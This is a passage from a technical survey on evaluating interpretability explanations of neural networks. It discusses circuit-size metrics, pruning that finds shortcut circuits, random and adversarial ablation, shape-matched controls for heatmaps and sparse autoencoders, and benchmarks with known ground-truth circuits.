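where $C_k$ is the circuit that the method finds when it may use at most a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards methods for finding components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It is meant to reward methods for finding every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones.

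Both measures assume that a good method can reproduce the behaviour with few edges. Suppose that a mechanism really needs 40% of the edges, and that faithfulness is 0 below that size and 1 above it. Even a method that finds the mechanism perfectly gets a CMD of 0.4. This doesn't distort the comparison if every method needs 40% of the edges, but a method that reproduces the behaviour with 5% of them through an accidental cancellation will score better than one that finds the mechanism.

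The four-component example shows how this can happen. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits that different methods might return when allowed up to one, two, three or four components. The areas are calculated as in the benchmark, by starting from an empty circuit with a faithfulness of 0 and joining the points with straight lines.

| Method | Faithfulness at each limit | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
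| Adds the suppressing component last | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| Adds the suppressing component third | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Adds the suppressing component first | −2, −1, 0, 1 | −0.63 | 1.63 |
| Always returns one helpful component, until it has to return the whole model | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The method that starts with the largest-effect component gets the worst CMD, and the method that leaves out the suppression for as long as possible gets the best, even though CMD is the measure intended to credit harmful components. A real network has many thousands of edges, so one cancellation would affect the score less, but CMD does not prevent this distortion.

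The measures are also not very sensitive to differences among very small circuits. Five of the ten sizes tested are at or below 2% of the edges, but they have only about 3% of the weight because the area is computed on a linear scale. In GPT-2 small, reaching perfect faithfulness with 32 edges instead of 320 would improve the CMD by less than 0.01, even though a person would find the smaller circuit far easier to study.

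To compare circuits of components, such as attention heads, with circuits of edges, Mueller and colleagues count each component as all of its outgoing edges. Circuits of components therefore score badly. For name completion in GPT-2 small, a method that selects edges had a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better), while its counterpart that selects components had 0.38. Mueller and colleagues explain that circuits of components can't be as sparse. The counting rule is defensible, because keeping a component does keep all its outgoing edges, but the gap doesn't show that the second method chose the wrong components.

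An area score can also rank two models differently from a faithfulness threshold. In the comparison of the standard and adversarially trained models, the area score for how well partial circuits recovered the behaviour was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. Yet the standard model needed four to eight times as many edges to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

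Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used circuit size to compare weight-sparse language models with ordinary dense ones. In November 2025 they reported training small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They expected the weight-sparse models to have simpler circuits because each neuron can interact with only a few others.

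They wrote 20 tasks, each of which requires the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, as in the quotation-mark task described earlier. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Their interpretability score is the geometric mean of these circuits' edge counts. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505. Halving either circuit lowers the geometric mean by the same factor, so one very large circuit can't dominate the result.

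The pruning procedure learns a switch for every node, meaning every neuron or channel. A switch that is off fixes its node at its average value over the training data. The procedure adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

It then changes the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss. Pruned circuits often gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

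Circuits in weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same loss in dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the results promising but says they don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

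In one of several checks, Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. This is useful evidence that the circuit matters, but the one-component circuit in the suppression example would pass the same check.

The work on brackets provides better evidence. Working out what the nodes did took about a day for each of three circuits. One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the full, unpruned model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also cause one. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. A circuit that reproduced the training examples by accident would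 be unlikely to predict new errors in the full model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that size is only a proxy for interpretability and that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Causal scrubbing replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, not just its average, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues argue that using averages is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because putting a network into unusual states should usually harm its performance.

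That argument would be sound for a circuit chosen at random. But pruning tries many combinations of nodes and keeps the one that performs best, so it can find the unusual cases in which ablation helps.

### A nonsense task solved with thirty nodes

A researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme tested this worry in a replication published in February 2026. The researcher trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the name-completion task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

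The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, with nodes that seemed to detect male names or question words. But four further experiments suggested that the circuits often didn't describe what the full model was doing.

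The researcher first replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one. The correct next word became "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's. A language model would not normally learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Size therefore distinguished the real behaviour from the invented one, but only by a factor of three, and a 30-node circuit for a real task would have seemed a success.

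The circuits could also omit an essential step. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns contained none of the nodes that direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence passed on little except information about the name.

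Other nodes changed their function. One node responded negatively to women's names in the pruned model, but positively to men's names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model.

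The remaining experiment tested generalisation. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the pronoun that follows should match the first name. The researcher pruned using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. On these, a circuit can succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun for 89% of these sentences and 81% of those in which the names had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

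The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. These circuits used the wrong rule, while others from the same model and settings used the right one, and the training loss did not distinguish between them.

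Part of the problem may be layer normalisation, a step that rescales a model's activations to a standard size. Suppose a hundred nodes each contribute a little to the correct answer. A circuit with only five of them produces a much weaker signal, but its activations are also smaller overall, so normalisation amplifies them more. The five nodes can then produce a confident answer that they couldn't have produced in the full model. Rescaling the final logits, as Gao and colleagues did, could similarly hide a weak signal.

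To prevent this, the researcher fixed the amount of rescaling at its value in the full model. The circuits became much larger for the same loss. They generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The researcher had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so luck in those settings may explain the difference.

The choice of ablation had a similar effect on size. Setting nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. The researcher preferred small circuits, so they adopted zero ablation early on, before anyone had checked faithfulness. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, even if that meant using about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

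These results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against training models with sparse weights. They don't show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues have the same faults, since those came from different models and used averages. But they leave the sixteenfold difference open to question, because if pruning finds shortcuts in both sparse and dense models, the ratio partly compares the sizes of the shortcuts. The researcher proposed repeating the comparison with a pruning method that produces more faithful circuits.

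In their study of variance, Wu and colleagues examined two coding tasks in the models released by Gao and colleagues and found that the sparse models still used different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. These circuits overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. A small circuit found with one kind of prompt may therefore describe how the model handles that wording rather than the task in general.

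### Random and adversarial ablation

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which lets errors cancel. Researchers can instead ablate random parts of what lies outside the circuit and leave the rest running. If nothing outside the circuit matters, the output should be the same whichever parts are ablated.

For the one-component circuit in the suppression example, there are eight ways to keep or ablate the other three components:

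| Kept outside the circuit | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One helpful component (two ways) | 2 |
| Both helpful components | 3 |
| Only the suppressing component | −1 |
| The suppressing component and one helpful component (two ways) | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

The usual test compares only two of the eight cases, the one where nothing is kept and the one where everything is. The output is wrong in the other six, and the mean squared error over all eight is 1.5. No circuit with fewer than four components passes a test of every case, because switching any omitted component on or off changes the output.

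A network with thousands of components has too many combinations to ablate each one, and a random sample may miss the revealing ones. Adversarial ablation searches for the combination that changes the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses it in a method that splits a model's weights into small parts and identifies which parts an output depends on. The paper reports that, in drawing graphs of these parts, adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which ones really affected the output.

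An adversary with no restrictions would also reject good explanations. In some theoretical models, a network stores more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive circuits each add a little noise. Suppose 50 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Together they cancel out, but an adversary can ablate only the negative ones, which shifts the output by 0.5. An explanation that correctly ignored all 100 would then fail, and it would have to include them to pass. Unrestricted adversarial tests would therefore favour circuits that are too large.

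The remedy is to make the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. Random noise differs from input to input, so a combination that exploits it on one input won't work on the next. The adversary will still expose a suppressing component that matters on many inputs.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of values for the ablated components. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, circuits found with zero ablation had 20 neurons on average, but only 58% of them stayed faithful throughout the range. Circuits found by the search that required a proof had 17 neurons on average, and all of them stayed faithful. For traffic signs, the zero-ablation circuits averaged 33 components and 38% stayed faithful, while the circuits with a proof averaged 34 components and all stayed faithful. In these experiments, a circuit's size was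 almost no indication of whether it was reliable.

Under certain conditions, a proof that also covers a range of inputs makes the faithfulness rule monotonic, so removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit. But finding a circuit with these proofs took about 12 minutes for digits and 90 minutes for small colour photographs, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search. Current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

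### Testing components instead of connections

A circuit's size can also mislead when the test is coarser than the circuit, as it was for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Suppose a component sends its output to 40 later components and the circuit includes only one of these connections. If the test keeps the whole component, the other 39 connections also carry their normal signals. The circuit's measured performance then reflects all 40 connections, although its size counts only one of them.

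In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, a model should continue with "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies, and identified a core of connections that appeared under every condition.

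This core's accuracy across the five models ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only its own connections, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of its components. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where the core could barely do the task by itself but looked nearly perfect when the test kept whole components.

These figures are for the shared core, which is smaller than any of the full circuits. In all but the smallest model, the full circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when the researchers tested only the selected connections. So some circuits pass this kind of test, and it shows when a circuit is too small to work without connections it leaves out. A test of whole components is still appropriate if the researcher claims only that those components matter and counts all their connections, as Mueller and colleagues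 do.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits of different sizes and with different connections could do the same job. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently larger than circuits for common ones. In the largest model, they contained 3.2% of the connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Connections found only for one group of words improved performance on the other groups almost as much as on their own. This suggests that the search had kept different parts of a shared mechanism, rather than that rare words need a more complex one.

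Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit did about as well on the data from the other searches as on its own. A researcher who ran several searches and published the smallest circuit would be choosing among circuits that work about equally well, without evidence that the model uses the one with the fewest connections. It is better to combine the searches by keeping the connections that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

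## Comparing an explanation with controls of the same shape

A circuit of 30 nodes means little by itself, because pruning also found a 30-node circuit for a nonsense task. To interpret a size or a score, we need to know what an explanation with little or no information about the model would have achieved. For this comparison, the researcher builds a shape-matched control, which is a second explanation with the same shape but less information about the model, and runs the same test on both. If the scores barely differ, the test is responding to something the two explanations share, such as their shape.

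For the two gazelle heatmaps, the controls would be random speckle and randomly placed discs. Suppose they produced these scores, where higher is better:

| Heatmap | Score | Average score of its controls | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Disc | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The disc has the higher raw score, but a disc in the wrong place would get most of that score. The scattered map beats its controls by a larger margin. Comparing the two margins assumes that a shape adds as much to the score of an informative map as to that of an uninformative one, which may be false. A safer claim is only that each map beats its own controls. An uninformative map would have a 1% chance of outscoring all of 99 random controls of the same shape.

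Beating an empty control shows only that an explanation contains some information, so a partly wrong explanation can pass. A harder control is an explanation that contains some information itself, such as a circuit with a few of its edges exchanged.

### Building the controls

No control matches every property of the original. These are some ways to build one:

| Control | How to build it | What it matches | What it leaves unmatched |
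|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled map | Shuffle the pixel values | Gini index, entropy | Contiguity |
| Moved map | Shift the whole pattern, wrapping it round at the edges | Gini index, entropy, most of the contiguity | Position in the picture |
| Reversed map | Give the highest value to the lowest-ranked pixel, and so on | Gini index, entropy | The region that the top-ranked pixels form |
| Partly random SAE | Fix the directions or the encoder at random values and train the rest | Number of latents, L0 | Reconstruction error, how often each latent is active |
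| Random circuit | Collect random paths from input to output | Number of edges | Number of components, edges in each layer |
| Edited circuit | Exchange some edges for others outside the circuit | Number of edges | Whether the edges form complete paths |

The unmatched properties matter when they affect the test score. A scrambled map is a poor control for a compact one on ROAR, since that test favours blobs. Moving the map keeps the blob intact but changes its position. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob may score higher than one in the corner even if neither has anything to do with the network. A researcher could instead use the map that the same method produced for a different photograph, which would usually keep the central position. But that map may contain real information about the network, and then the comparison would understate how good the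 original is.

### A ranking and its inverse

Researchers often compare a heatmap's deletion score with the score of one random ranking. A single random ranking may happen to be unusually good or bad, and averaging over many takes more computation. *Evaluate with the Inverse* replaces the random ranking with the reversed one. For example, the values 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. If $q(e)$ is the score of map $e$, the quality gap estimate is

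$$\text{QGE} = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}}).$$

Every ranking is the reverse of exactly one other, so the gap averages zero over all possible rankings. A positive gap therefore suggests that a map is better than average for that input.

The researchers checked this on two datasets small enough to try every ranking. One had ten input features and so 3,628,800 possible rankings. The gap put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score. Subtracting the average score of random rankings did as well only when more than six were averaged, whereas using the inverse takes only one extra evaluation.

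The advantage depended on the size of the pixel blocks used in the test. On ImageNet, using the inverse instead of one random ranking raised the rank correlation with the original score by 0.11 to 0.15 with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 with single pixels. The inverse gave almost no gain for Faithfulness Correlation, a score that varies a lot between runs on the same input.

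Another experiment tested whether scores are stable when the input or network changes slightly and change when either changes drastically. On small pictures of clothing, the deletion score's reliability (where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 with the inverse and 0.58 with a random ranking.

But agreement with the original score is desirable only if that score is fair. If a deletion test favours speckle, a gap that preserves the test's order will favour speckle too. As with the symmetric relevance gain, the two rankings also delete regions of different shapes. The gap is therefore more useful for testing whether one map's order matters for a given image than for comparing maps of different shapes.

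### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built controls for SAEs by preventing part of each SAE from learning. In one control, every latent's direction stayed at its random starting value and the encoder learned to use these directions. In a looser version, the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started. In the third control, the encoder's directions stayed random, so the SAE could learn only each latent's activation threshold and what that latent added to the reconstruction.

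The controls had the same number of latents as the fully trained SAEs and the same L0. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
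| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the best control for each task came close to the trained SAE, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability. No single control came this close on every task. The one that matched the trained SAE on editing was noticeably worse at probing, and the best control for probing was much worse at editing.

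The probing result is the clearest sign of a shape preference. Guessing would score 0.50, so the SAE with random directions had 87% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Probing picks the best latent for each concept, so a large dictionary can score well because of its size.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as a city's country, and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, so the baseline is about 0.5. The random directions' score of 0.55 is therefore poor. In layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so we can learn little from the controls' similar scores there.

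The control that did best on editing was also far from uninformative. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature's direction almost certainly lies more than 37 degrees from every random starting direction. But a latent can contain information about a feature without aligning fully with it. A direction that tilts 37 degrees from its start towards a perpendicular feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

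Results with tighter limits support this reading. When the directions could move at most 26 degrees, the editing score was 0.71, and at 18 degrees it was 0.68. When they couldn't move at all, it fell to 0.56. Editing therefore seems to depend on what the directions have learned. Probing showed no such pattern, with scores of 0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67 as the limit tightened.

Full training still helped in most comparisons. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a control. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of these and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and suggest that developers of new designs report how far they beat these controls.

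### SAEs for untrained transformers

Another way to vary the information is to change the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with the same settings on trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Some of the random versions were the models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They did this both with and without randomising the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

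They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, the automatic interpretability test that uses marked words. In many settings, the latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers.

The test can detect a lack of structure. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. Fuzzing scores for this control were close to chance.

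One reply is that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. A random network still receives words, and it gives different words different activations. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with activations $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE trained on the output could therefore learn a latent for the word "short", and the description "fires on the word *short*" would be true of the random network. In other toy experiments, random networks even made their inputs easier to describe with a few active latents.

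If this reply is right, the high scores aren't errors and don't show that the test favours a particular shape of explanation, but they do limit what a high score can establish. A latent that scores well may reflect something the model learned, or a property of the text that would still be present in an untrained network. Loss recovered can't distinguish these possibilities, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

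Heap and colleagues found that the random and trained models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. But spread isn't a measure of abstraction by itself, since it was also high for the control with meaningless embeddings.

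### Random circuits

For circuits, the usual control is a random subgraph with the same number of edges. *MechRL* used this control to check the circuits its program found, which kept several hundred edges or more. These random subgraphs had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven behaviours that the program had not seen in training.

This control is easy to beat. If we keep a random 2% of a network's edges, a particular route of three connections survives with a probability of 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and most of the remaining edges lead nowhere. *MechRL* also used a harder control, with the same number of edges, chosen because a gradient-based method scored them highest. Its circuits were at least as faithful as this control on nine of ten behaviours, which is a better test of the search than the random comparison.

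In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made the random circuits more realistic by building them from complete paths between input and output. They drew 100 for each comparison and tested whether a published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. They could also make the test harder by giving the random circuits more edges.

The published circuits for name completion and for a task called Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions (the docstring task) and one for continuing repeated text were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

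These percentages can't rank the four circuits. If each edge had a 90% chance of surviving, a random circuit would contain every edge of a given 24-edge circuit about 8% of the time, but every edge of a given 200-edge circuit less than once in a billion draws. The comparison is therefore easier for a large circuit, because random circuits nearly always lack some of its edges. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are sensitive to size.

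Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random one of equal size. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test. Oddly, for name completion and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This happened when the removed signals were replaced with signals from corrupted inputs, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

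The same approach works for single edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the output changed. If removing one of the circuit's original edges changes the output no more than that, the edge is probably unnecessary. They could remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth from the name-completion circuit without making either less faithful.

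### Equal size and the wrong order

Matching a control to an explanation in size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits with the same number of components gets the higher faithfulness score.

The researchers started from published circuits for four tasks and made rival circuits by swapping some components for others outside the original circuit. In the Greater-Than circuit, which has 235 edges, they swapped between 1 and 176 of them. They made 30 versions at each of six levels of editing and compared every version with every other.

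Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's, using 100 prompts and one of three kinds of replacement for the signals outside the circuit. These were signals from other prompts, averages and zeros. The second score, $Q$, serves as the yardstick. It measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, always with replacement signals from other prompts. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of answers that name a later year. A pair is misranked if

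$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B),$$

where $B$ is the better circuit by the yardstick and $W$ the worse one.

When ablation used signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits. The rate was 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse by the yardstick. Zero ablation also ranked circuits with half of their edges exchanged above the published circuit in 26 of 30 cases, even though the published circuit named a later year 99.7% of the time and the edited ones averaged 55.7%.

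Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each edge from gradients, ACDC removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP trains a switch for each edge. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared its circuits only with one another. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the four language-model tasks:

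| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The errors behind the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column were mostly small. The median loss from following the wrong ranking was 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on tasks with one answer per prompt this is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of 5 points or more. Many of the others may reflect the choice of prompts, especially as $F$ and $Q$ used different ones. The edited Greater-Than circuits are much stronger evidence of a serious failure, at least for zero ablation.

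Two other faithfulness scores, which measure the margin between right and wrong answers, had similar error rates on the circuits from the search methods. In about 8% of the comparisons, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

### A yardstick that also ablates

$Q$ also depends on ablation. It replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, so it may favour circuits that happen to tolerate this replacement. When zero ablation disagrees with $Q$, either could be wrong.

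The two scores can also disagree for a reason unrelated to ablation. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The first circuit does better on $Q$ because it gives the same answer as the model. The second does better on $F$ because its probabilities are far closer to the model's, even though its answer is different. $F$ arguably gives the better ranking here. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near the boundary between two answers can affect $Q$ in this way.

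The best evidence for using signals from other prompts in the yardstick comes from ten additional small transformers with specified computations, where the correct circuit is known without using $Q$. For one of these models, an edited circuit scored better than the correct one under zero ablation in 129 of 180 comparisons, including all 30 in which three quarters of the edges had been exchanged. With signals from other prompts, edited circuits scored better in at most 9.3% of comparisons for any of the ten models. The results might differ in a large language model.

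A high $Q$ doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues say they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, which is only one requirement of a correct explanation.

The researchers suspect that the rankings go wrong because ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain. Two circuits of equal size can react differently to those changes, so the score partly measures how robust each circuit is to them. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of the search methods' circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least half a percentage point. They then restored some signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model, without changing the circuits.

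They grouped the missing connections by the component that receives them and restored between 5% and 80% of the groups, trying ten random selections at each of five levels. If a selection corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts, they checked it on the second. At least one selection passed both checks in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, about 5% of the groups was enough, typically one group of 17 connections.

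This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit ranks higher, and the check on new prompts makes it unlikely that the reversals were flukes. It is weaker evidence that the original signals favour the better circuit. Geng and colleagues note that restored signals may supply information that a circuit couldn't compute itself. They also allowed up to 50 attempts to reverse each pair's ranking, and ran no matched random controls. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals reverses a correct ranking.

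## Known answers, invariance and description length

Geng and colleagues had to judge one ablation score by another, because nobody knows the correct circuit in a large language model. Researchers can avoid this problem in three ways, but all three still involve assumptions about the explanation's shape. They can build a dataset or a network for which they already know the correct explanation. They can redesign the test so that an irrelevant property, such as the choice of coordinates, no longer affects the score. Or they can count the bits needed to write down the explanation and its errors.

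### Truth in the data and truth in the weights

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates each question also identifies the object the question is about. The background is a plain grey surface, so a correct heatmap should highlight the sphere.

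A common way to compare a heatmap with an object is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area covered by either. Arras and colleagues argue that this favours maps covering the whole object, even though the network may need only part of it. They propose two other scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lies inside the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

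Mass accuracy solves the problem, but rank accuracy only partly solves it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the sphere covers 1,000, and the network uses only 200 pixels along its edge. An accurate map marks those 200 equally and gives zero to the rest, so its mass accuracy is 1. To reach the 1,000 pixels that rank accuracy counts, we need another 800 from the 9,800 tied at zero, and on average only about 65 of those fall inside the sphere. The map's rank accuracy is therefore about 0.27, while a less accurate map that fills the whole sphere scores 1.

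For harder questions, even which objects are relevant is debatable. To count the things to the left of a grey cube, a network has to find both the cube and the things it counts. Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, and they provide several masks for each such question.

A trained network may also not use the evidence that the designers planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edges both indicated the class. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edges. A heatmap that correctly gave no weight to the centre would have failed a test that expected it to highlight all the planted objects.

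They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common of several colours in an image. For each colour, three detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and each outputs 1 if its value matches. The network adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, so only a complete match gives 1. It then counts the matches. We know from the weights that every pixel of a listed colour matters equally.

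Zhang and colleagues arranged the coloured pixels in patches, which may help methods that tend to draw patches. But the network only counts the pixels, so scattering them over the image would not change its output or the importance of any pixel. A researcher could therefore test for a shape preference by checking whether a score ranks the true map first both when the pixels are in patches and when they are scattered. Zhang and colleagues point out that failing their test counts against an explanation method, but passing it doesn't prove that the method is faithful for other networks.

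*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. The researchers start with a simple program and assign each of its steps to a component of a transformer. During training, they replace the value of a step with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the corresponding component, and train the transformer to give the same output as the program. Other components could still contribute to the answer, so they also replace the signals of components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output.

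In these models, the true circuit consists of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the other components' signals can vary without affecting the answer. Real models contain backup components and components that suppress the right answer. If a search assumes that everything outside a small circuit is dispensable, that is true here by construction, so the benchmark can't test how the search would do where the assumption is false.

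### A heatmap metric chosen by its agreement with a mask

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used a planted answer to compare metrics for scoring explanations, rather than the explanations themselves. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same distribution of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. They trained four networks, made heatmaps with ten methods, and measured the cosine similarity between each heatmap and the shape's true mask. They reasoned that a good metric should correlate with this similarity.

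The metric that correlated best was their own, ARCC, which combines three numbers:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

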